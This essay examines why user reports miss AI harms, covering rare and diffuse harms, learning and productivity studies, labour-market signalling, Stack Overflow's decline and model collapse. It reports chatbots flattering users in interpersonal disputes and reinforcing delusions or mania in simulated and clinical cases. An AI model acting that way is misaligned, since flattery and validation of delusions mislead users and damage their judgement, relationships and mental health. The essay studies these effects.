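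The rating rises along with the harm because the chatbot's agreement causes both. People like being told they acted reasonably, so they rate the chatbot higher. They also become surer that they were right, and so see less reason to apologise. That certainty may raise the rating further, since users who believe they were right will think the chatbot judged the matter well. Hearing the other person's point of view might have interrupted this process, but Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention it. Users give their rating before the friendship cools, and nobody asks the friend to rate the chatbot.

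Users know that AI flatters them, but they don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more dogmatic about morals, according to Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, quoted in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Participants in the study rated the flattering and the critical AI as equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When asked about someone who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, one model wrote that the behaviour seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

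If flattering replies do harm and users rate them higher, then a high rating for this kind of advice is weak evidence of harm rather than benefit, because the user is slightly more likely to have received a flattering reply. Cheng and colleagues warn that companies that train their models to please users in the moment may also make the models more flattering.

How much harm the flattery did is less certain. The experiments compared the flattering chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral chatbot. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports that the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism pushing people towards an apology. In the live chats, participants discussed disputes from their own lives that were chosen to be ambiguous, and no one established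 who had been at fault. A few of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured people's intentions just after the conversation and did not follow their relationships afterwards.

### Good practice and a worse exam

AI can improve students' performance during practice while reducing how much they learn. They see the better performance immediately, but they find out how much they have learned only later, when they have to work without AI.

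Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested this with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton. During maths practice, one group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only its usual materials, such as the textbook. Everyone then sat an exam without AI.

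| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A student who judged by the practice sessions would have concluded that both chatbots helped and that GPT Tutor helped enormously, but neither improved exam results. Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch and so did less of the thinking that practice is for.

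Even the exam wouldn't have shown an individual student that the chatbot had lowered their score, because that took a comparison with a control group. Someone from the GPT Base group who scored 50 would have scored about 60 without the chatbot, if the average effect applied to them. But they saw only the 50, which they could put down to a hard paper or a bad night's sleep.

A more recent experiment had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 undergraduates attended two sessions about a week apart and were randomly assigned to have access to AI or not in the first. All took the tests without it. Students who had been allowed AI learned more and rated the experience 11% more enjoyable. They most often asked the AI to explain a concept.

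In that experiment, a student who enjoyed studying with AI and thought it had helped would probably have been right. But a good session can't be a reliable sign of learning if it can come before either a better test result or a worse exam result. How students use AI may matter more, since students who ask for an explanation still have to think, unlike those who ask for the answer. The wider evidence is still mixed. FutureEd, discussing the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, describes growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that learning requires.

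Programmers may also notice AI's benefits before its harms, since they can feel more productive on the day they write the code, before they know how many bugs it has. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes usage records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. There was no control group, so something other than AI may have contributed to these trends.

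### What users are in a position to know

Users are the best judges of some of AI's effects on their own lives. They know what they are trying to achieve, whether they enjoy the work and how tiring they find it. If a programmer says that AI makes the day more pleasant, researchers have no grounds to correct them.

The METR trial gives this objection some support. After it ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some had said that working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues doubt that so many developers kept using it only because they misjudged their speed, and think they were getting something of real value. Easier work could well be worth taking 19% longer. But people can judge that tradeoff only if they know AI is slowing them down, and these developers thought it was saving them time.

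When users say what AI caused, they are explaining their experience as well as reporting it, and people can misexplain even their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people saw pairs of invented work emails and chose which one they would rather have AI help them draft. Across 750 choices, they favoured AI for emails that would take effort to write, and urgency made no measurable difference. But when asked afterwards what had mattered most, they ranked urgency first.

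Lai and colleagues overstate this when they call it a complete inversion, because effort ranked a close second. More strikingly, people mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. A survey that asks people to look back over months of AI use gives them even more opportunity to revise their account in hindsight.

Users get some comparisons right. The developers in the METR trial said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work, and the measured slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. They could tell where AI was more useful, even though they were wrong about its average effect. Very large effects are also hard to mistake. Someone whose estimate is off by 40 percentage points could mistake a modest slowdown for a speedup, but would still notice the benefit on a job that takes ten times as long by hand. Some people can also see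 the counterfactual clearly. The Ukrainian office worker who built a text-to-speech program knows what conversations with friends were like before it existed.

The same limits apply when users report harm. A student who blames AI for a poor exam result is also comparing what happened with what they imagine would have happened without it. The Turkish experiment makes the student's explanation more believable, but some students in the control group, who had no chatbot, must have done badly too. Someone who feels that their memory or concentration has worsened since they began using AI has also grown older, and may have changed jobs or slept badly. The productivity experiments found that people overrated AI's benefits, but didn't test whether people who worry about AI overrate its damage.

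## Rare severe harms and small widespread ones

Even if researchers picked users at random and every user accurately reported all the effects they could notice AI having on them, the reports could still miss a harm that was too rare to affect anyone in the sample or too slight for the people affected to notice.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons published series of operations in which no patient had died, or in which nothing had gone wrong at all. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) reminded them that the Canadian statistician Hanley had worked out how high the risk of a rare harm could still be after a series in which it never occurred.

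If each patient has a probability p of injury, the chance that n patients in a row all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the smaller that chance, and it falls to 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If the true risk were higher than 3/n, a clean record of n operations would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. 3/n is therefore the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk, a result known as the *rule of three*. It works even for fairly small numbers. For 20 patients, for example, it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

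Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder. None recorded a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on how many operations a report covered.

If a thousand AI users all have good experiences, the upper limit on the rate of harm is still 0.3%, or three million people among a billion users. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). A sample of a thousand will usually contain no cases of a harm that affects fewer than about 0.07% of users.

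| True rate of harm | People harmed among a billion users | Chance that 1,000 random users include none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 million | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 37% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 99% |

Most people base their opinion on far fewer than a thousand users. Someone who knows 50 AI users, none of them harmed, could rule out only rates of harm above about 6%, even if those 50 were a random sample.

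The rule also assumes that any harm in the sample would be reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of medical trials not to interpret a count of zero until they have asked how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If only one harmed user in ten would mention the harm, a thousand reports that mention none put the upper limit on the rate of harm at 3% rather than 0.3%, and if no harmed user would mention it, the reports set no upper limit.

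Critics of AI can also misuse the rule, by treating three million as an estimate of how many people AI has harmed. It is the upper limit from a sample of a thousand people that showed no harm, and the true number could be zero. Suppose one chatbot is tested on 100 people and another on 10,000, and neither test finds any harm. The upper limits are 3% and 0.03%, but the first chatbot may be no more dangerous than the second.

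Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. They recommend combining the data with existing knowledge of the risk. Supposedly neutral starting points don't avoid the problem, because they give different estimates. After a thousand reports of no harm, someone who began by treating every possible rate of harm as equally likely would put the rate at about 0.1% on average. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives half that. Among a billion users, the two estimates differ by 500,000 people, and neither uses any knowledge about chatbots.

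The rule of three suits harms that rarely have another cause, such as a severed artery during an appendix operation. Psychosis and suicide happen with or without AI, so a researcher has to detect an increase in their rate, which is much harder. Suppose 10 people in 10,000 develop some illness each year without AI, and AI raises this to 11. Among 100 million users, that is 10,000 extra cases a year. By the standard formula, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the increase would need about 1.6 million people who use AI and another 1.6 million who don't.

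### What OpenAI counted

AI companies have enough conversation records to find events that would rarely turn up in a survey. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of users who show possible signs of each of three kinds of trouble. The last column below applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users reported for that month in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

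| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users belong in more than one row, and the message figure for suicide includes less explicit signs that the user figure leaves out. With a billion weekly users, the same percentages would give 700,000 people in the first row and 1.5 million in each of the others. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved and users' behaviour changed, and it has since released new models.

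The percentages are small enough for a survey to miss. About half of all random samples of 1,000 weekly users would include nobody with signs of psychosis or mania.

The table is not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT, partly because the signs are hard to detect. OpenAI explains that its system, like a test for a rare disease, has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.02% of users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.07% of users, and nearly three-quarters of those will be false alarms. A system with no false alarms that missed half the real cases would also flag 0.07% if the true rate were 0.14%.

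epocrates, a medical news and reference service, describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the share that concerned mental health depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined that category. When they counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person sought help with a psychological problem, the share was 0.21%.

The weekly figures also can't be turned into yearly ones without knowing whether the same people show signs each week. A rate of 0.07% a week is 0.07% a year if they are always the same people, and 3.6% if they are different people every week.

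Even a perfect count of people in crisis wouldn't show how ChatGPT affected them. People became psychotic or suicidal long before chatbots existed, and some of those who do so now will tell a chatbot about it. The chatbot may then make them worse, make no difference or persuade them to call a helpline. If it worsened the condition of 10% of the 560,000 and improved that of 5%, 28,000 more people would end the week worse off than better off. If the percentages were swapped, the balance would reverse, but OpenAI's count would stay the same. Anthropic's counts of conversations with the potential to disempower users have the same limitation.

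Tests of the chatbots themselves show how a model replies to someone in crisis, which is only one step in how harm occurs. In August 2026, Transluce, which evaluates AI models, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model versions and 157 invented users. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed many of the invented users to be difficult cases, so these aren't rates among real users, but they suggest that a person in crisis is now less likely to get a dangerous reply than when those older models were in wide use.

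Hospital records come closer to measuring harm. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related keywords in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, read the matches, and classified 28 patients (0.013% of the 215,712) as having used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had mostly amplified existing symptoms, and that it had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

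Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, says the same of the evidence on AI and psychosis in general. Someone may spend all night talking to a chatbot because they are starting to have delusions. The count of 28 could also be too low, since it depends on clinicians learning about the chatbot use and recording it. The records also don't show anyone who stayed out of hospital because a chatbot persuaded them to sleep or see a doctor early.

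Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of messages and its 0.07% is a share of users in one week. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the similar numbers measure different quantities, so neither study can confirm the other.

### Geoffrey Rose and the prevention paradox

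A harm can also go unnoticed because it is small. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why doctors should care about small risks that are widely shared. He pointed out that why one person has high blood pressure is a different question from why a whole population has so much of it. Comparing people within the population may answer only the first question. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, studies would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking couldn't explain why one smoker got it and another didn't.

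Rose also showed that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. A woman under 30 was much less likely than a woman over 40 to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but women under 30 had so many more babies that they accounted for about half of all cases. This leads to what Rose called the *prevention paradox*, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. If everybody eats slightly less salt, fewer people have strokes, but hardly anyone can say that it did them any good.

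A small harm to everyone can also produce many severe cases. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and doctors consider anyone more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average, or 2.28% of people, to have a clinical problem. Now suppose AI makes everyone lonelier by 0.1 SD, which is close to some effects measured in experiments on technology use. The share above the threshold rises to 2.87%, which is about 600,000 more people in a population of 100 million.

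Nobody could feel the shift that caused this. It is one point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10, and most people's answers vary by more than that between a good day and a bad one. If a researcher randomly picked one person from the population with AI and one from the same population without it, the person with AI would be lonelier only 53% of the time. The people who crossed the threshold would attribute their loneliness to a divorce or a move to a new city, and they'd mostly be right, because those events had already brought them close to the threshold.

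This is also a reason not to give too much weight to the 600,000 people who crossed the threshold. Each was already within 0.1 SD of it, so AI made them only slightly lonelier, as it did everyone else. Crossing the threshold matters if life gets much worse near it, for example because people beyond it are far more likely to stop working or attempt suicide. If suffering rises evenly with the score, crossing adds no further harm, and the total is 0.1 SD for each of 100 million people.

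The calculation assumes that the whole distribution moves by the same amount, but an average shift of 0.1 SD can arise in other ways, with very different results.

| Change in the population | Share beyond the threshold | Extra people per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone worsens by 0.1 SD | 2.87% | 600,000 |
| One person in ten, chosen at random, worsens by 1 SD | 3.63% | 1.36 million |
| The average worsens by 0.1 SD, but the spread narrows by 5% | 2.28% | 0 |

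In the second row, the people affected would probably notice the harm, so accurate reports from a large random sample could reveal it. In the third row, the average person is lonelier, but there are no extra clinical cases.

Rose had evidence that some distributions move more or less as a whole. In 1990, Rose and the statistician Simon Day found that, across 52 populations in 32 countries, those with higher average blood pressure had more people with dangerously high blood pressure. Weight and alcohol intake followed the same pattern. AI's effect on loneliness might not, because people vary so much in how much they use AI and what they use it for.

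An experiment can measure a shift that none of its participants can feel, because individual ups and downs average out across a group. By the same formula, about 1,600 people with AI and 1,600 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD. That's a thousandth of the number needed to detect the rare illness.

### Harms that build up with use

Some harms may start too small to matter and then grow with repeated use. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot keeps endorsing the same interpretation and learns which explanations the person accepts, until the person finds other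 explanations harder to consider. Li and colleagues don't claim that this happens with every chatbot.

They use *trajectory neglect* to mean underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single replies and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see. First, unlike a dangerous answer, a gradual change in someone's confidence or reliance on AI leaves no single document to inspect. Second, the cause is hard to establish, since a person who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because they are isolated. Third, to measure the change, a researcher must choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, whereas they can score a single reply straight away.

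Users also have trouble seeing such changes in themselves. Someone who compares this week with last week will find almost no difference, even if comparing it with three years ago would startle them.

Whether small effects add up depends on how long they last. Suppose each day of AI use makes a person 0.001 SD lonelier. If these effects are permanent, they total 0.1 SD after 100 days and 0.365 SD after a year. If a tenth of the accumulated effect fades every day, the total never exceeds 0.01 SD, however long the person keeps using AI. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with an experiment that lasts one afternoon.

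People may also respond to the same use in opposite ways. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. An average effect near zero could hide one group that AI harms and another that it helps. But a researcher who checks enough subgroups will find one that appears harmed by chance, so Li and colleagues want subgroup analyses to be well designed.

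Li and colleagues argue that lower visibility doesn't make a harm less significant. They also say that repetition and personalisation don't establish harm, and that anyone who alleges harm must name an adverse outcome and test whether AI use leads to it. Invisibility isn't evidence of harm either. If users would notice nothing whether or not a harm existed, their noticing nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether it exists.

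They acknowledge that studies of long-term use are expensive and could delay useful products, so they ask for more evidence about a chatbot sold as a companion or personal adviser than about a tool for a single task. They also warn that looking for harmful patterns may mean storing people's most sensitive conversations, which could itself cause harm.

Small benefits are just as hard to notice. If AI made everyone 0.1 SD less lonely, the share of people beyond the clinical threshold would fall from 2.28% to 1.79%, or about 490,000 fewer people per 100 million. Hardly any of the people spared severe loneliness would know that AI had prevented it, so they would not report it in interviews.

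## Costs that fall on other people

A user can describe their own life accurately and still leave out the harms AI caused other people. In the sycophancy experiments, for instance, nobody heard from the other person in the quarrel.

### A thousand truthful users

Suppose that each of 1,000 people gains 10 units of well-being from using AI, and that each person's use lowers every other person's well-being by 0.02 units. If everyone uses AI, each person gains 10 units and loses 999 × 0.02 = 19.98, which leaves them 9.98 units worse off than if nobody used it.

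A person who stops using AI gives up the benefit of 10 and still loses 19.98 because the other 999 still use it. Each of the 1,000 people can therefore truthfully say that quitting would leave them worse off by 10. Here is the same example at different levels of use, compared with a world without AI.

| Number of users | Each user | Each non-user | Average per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
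| 300 | +4.02 | −6.00 | −2.99 |
| 501 | 0.00 | −10.02 | −5.00 |
| 1,000 | −9.98 | (none left) | −9.98 |

When there are 300 users, they are better off than they would be in a world without AI. Even if researchers asked them to imagine that world, the users would give good reports, all of them true, while the other 700 people lost more than the users gained. Those 700 would struggle to find out why, because each user does 19.98 of damage, twice what they gain, spread across 999 people in amounts too small for anyone to notice.

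The result depends on the size of the harm. If each person's use made every other person lose 0.01 instead of 0.02, each person would lose 9.99 in total and still come out slightly ahead. Users would say the same thing in both cases, since each would lose 10 by quitting.

Some costs to other people also cancel out in the total, as when AI only changes which applicant gets a job. Hiring gets worse overall only if something else happens, such as employers choosing less suitable people or everyone spending longer applying.

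### Cover letters that employers stop trusting

Before AI could write tailored cover letters, a tailored letter was some evidence that the applicant was good at the work, because tailoring took time and good applicants had more reason to spend it. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. The signal is informative only because it takes effort, so a tool that removes the effort helps the applicant but leaves the employer with less information.

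Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. An AI model scored 1.6 million of the letters on a scale from 0 to 18, using criteria such as whether the applicant seemed to have read the job post. It gave no credit for tailoring if the letter was nearly identical to another by the same applicant.

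Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting their price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care about the score, because the same worker wrote higher-scoring letters when they spent longer on them, and workers who spent longer on the application were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

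In April 2023 the platform introduced its own AI tool for writing applications. Letters from the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT, and applicants who spent more time on them got slightly lower scores. By 2024 a letter one standard deviation better was worth only $15, and a hired worker's score no longer predicted whether the job would end with a five-star rating. The average job also attracted 63 applications instead of 29, and an application's chance of success fell by 55%, though AI may not be the only reason.

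These records don't show who would have got the jobs without AI, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the data before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%. Workers as a group lose 4% of what they gain from the market, even after counting the time they save on writing. Employers gain slightly because lower wages more than make up for worse hires. The total loss is only 1%, so gains to other people offset most of the harm to able workers.

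Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same tool on the same platform, using more than 5 million letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Access raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5%, although that estimate was fragile. But the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% across the market, and it also weakened for letters written without the tool. Some of those letters may have been written with ChatGPT. Still, applicants who wrote careful letters by hand benefited less from doing so, because employers couldn't tell which letters were which.

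Employers adapted by giving more weight to workers' records on the platform, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of interviews or hires, in wages, or in how often workers completed the job. They regard this as preliminary, but it's the best evidence against a large aggregate harm here. If the total stayed the same while users of the tool got more callbacks, other applicants must have gotten fewer.

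Help with writing may also make applications more informative. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with 480,948 new jobseekers on an online labour market in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT. Half of them got suggestions on spelling, grammar and style while they wrote their profiles. This half were 8% more likely to find work, and employers rated them 8.84 out of 10, against 8.835 for the others. If the help had tricked employers into hiring worse people, the ratings should have dropped. The researchers think clearer writing made it easier for employers to see what applicants could do.

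That tool corrected what people had written, while the later one wrote the letter for them, so both findings could be right. The 2021 experiment also has the usual limitation that van Inwegen and colleagues couldn't measure how many of the extra hires took jobs that other applicants would have gotten, though they expected few did.

AI may not even help the applicant. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

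### Questions nobody posts

A question on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, can help thousands of later readers. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer stays in one person's chat history. The programmer usually benefits, because a chatbot replies in seconds and doesn't reject questions that have been asked before. But people who would have found the answer by searching no longer can, and future AI models may be less useful to everyone, since companies have trained models on these pages.

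People have largely stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the monthly counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT launches) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions, so they change over time. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, but by the end of October the count for that month had fallen to 1,175. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall is probably steeper than the counts show.

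The site was already in decline before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame its culture, including closing questions quickly and treating beginners harshly. But the earlier decline was much slower. If it had continued at its average rate since the peak, about 7% a year, the site would have received around 82,000 questions in September 2026. Even if the number had halved every year since ChatGPT's launch, it would have received about 7,700. It actually received 969, which is hard to explain without AI.

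Other signs of trouble predate ChatGPT. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a sister site for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about 3 hours to 13. But the most experienced members, who wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020, were already writing only 10.9% of them by 2022. Someone who compared only 2020 with 2025 would blame AI for a loss of experts that mostly happened before ChatGPT's release.

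How much later readers lose depends on which questions are missing. A thousandth question about how to write a loop adds almost nothing to the site. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its launch, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions disappeared mainly from topics that the site already covered well.

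These percentages are shares of a shrinking total, so they are less reassuring than they might seem. If they held across the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. Some of the lost questions would have produced answers that now exist nowhere in public.

Researchers disagree about who is leaving Stack Overflow. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites earlier work that found newer users leaving and experienced ones staying. The difference matters because a site still needs people who can answer hard questions, even if it can do without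 many beginners' questions.

In some places, people still ask each other for help. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit advice communities, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is a poor substitute. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide a fall as large as earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

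Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing and shrinking at different rates. Posts in one group, where people ask questions out of curiosity, fell by 18% after the launch, but the group had been shrinking about that fast for years. This finding is a good reason to distrust estimates of ChatGPT's early effect, including the well-known estimate that ChatGPT cut activity on Stack Overflow by 25% in six months. But it doesn't account for a 99% fall over nearly four years. The main Reddit comparison also stops in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI.

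The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. Han and colleagues cite research that found participation falling on both Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, while Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2025 study that found only limited effects on Wikipedia contributions.

Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that the knowledge isn't disappearing and that people are just getting it in a different way. That is fair for the millions of answers already on the site, which chatbots now pass on to people who would never have searched for them. It is less convincing for software released last month, which few of those answers cover.

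### Better stories that resemble one another

If many people take ideas from the same AI model, each may produce better work while their work as a whole becomes less varied. Doshi and Hauser demonstrated this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). In their experiment, some people wrote short stories unaided, and others could get ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but they were also more alike.

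Neither the reader nor the writer of a single story can tell from it whether stories are becoming less diverse. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that much of the dispute over AI and creativity comes from confusing the novelty of a single work with the diversity of a collection.

Lost variety can matter a lot when people are searching for something. Suppose ten teams each try a different approach to a problem, and each has an independent 10% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Now suppose AI raises each team's chance to 15% but leads them all to the same approach, so that they succeed or fail together. The chance that anyone succeeds drops to 15%, although every team can truthfully say that AI raised its own chance by half. These numbers are invented, and the second case is extreme because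 real teams would never be perfectly alike. In other work, such as confirming dentist's appointments, sameness does no harm.

Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes several, including three by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote its essays alone in those studies, so the gap might be smaller for people who use AI and then rewrite its text. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), people who worked with AI produced better results with less effort, but diversity kept falling as more of the population used the same AI agent. Finer control over the work and agents that behaved differently from one another preserved more diversity.

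The effect also appears outside writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play while players converged on similar openings. They may have converged partly because they learned to avoid bad openings.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people can write with AI without their work becoming alike. It reports two randomised trials in which people could use AI for creative writing. Some were rewarded for quality alone, and others for being original compared with their peers. The second group still used AI but copied less of its wording, and their texts were more varied as a set. So the harm depends partly on what people are trying to achieve, and a writer whose reader sees only one story has little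 reason to worry that it resembles other people's.

### A game in which AI helps at first

Sameness could also damage AI itself. When companies train AI models on text that earlier models wrote, the new models can lose variety and accuracy, which is called *model collapse*. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) use a model they call the collaboration game to work out what this could do to a population.

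People work in pairs, like two students on a joint assignment, and split the benefit equally. Each can do their part by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing. Work by hand is worth b and costs c_h in effort. AI costs less effort, c_a, but the value of its work, a, falls as the share of people who use it, x, goes up:

a = b − mx

Here m is the strength of model collapse. A person's payoff is half the combined value of both partners' work, minus the cost of their own effort. Over time, people copy whoever is doing better.

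One case that Baumann and colleagues plot has b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2.

| Share using AI | AI user's payoff | Payoff for working by hand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 2.86 | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 2.69 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The first person to switch to AI saves 0.5 in effort and hands in work that is just as good. The average payoff rises until an eighth of the population uses AI. At a quarter, the average is back where it started, but AI users still get more than anybody did before AI existed, so more people switch. They stop switching when half the population uses AI, and by then everyone is 10% worse off than before AI existed.

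Switching stops there because AI work is now worth 1 less than work by hand. The user bears half of that loss, which cancels the 0.5 they save in effort. Their partner bears the other half as an externality.

Baumann and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever people would have done the task without AI and some still do it by hand in the long run. Those who work by hand put in as much effort as before, but some of their partners now hand in weaker work, so they are worse off. AI users can't be doing better than those who work by hand, or more people would switch.

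The result depends mainly on AI getting worse as more people use it. In the example, everyone switches and ends up with 3 if m is zero, or 2.6 if collapse is mild (m = 0.4), both of which are better than 2.5. The proof requires some decline, but it doesn't have to be linear. The model also assumes that AI never does better work than a person, which is already false for some tasks, and that people would have done the work anyway. For chores that people often skip, such as transcribing a meeting, AI raises welfare in the game even when collapse is strong. Baumann and colleagues add that habits could undo some of this gain if people who get used to AI for chores start using it for work they would do better themselves.

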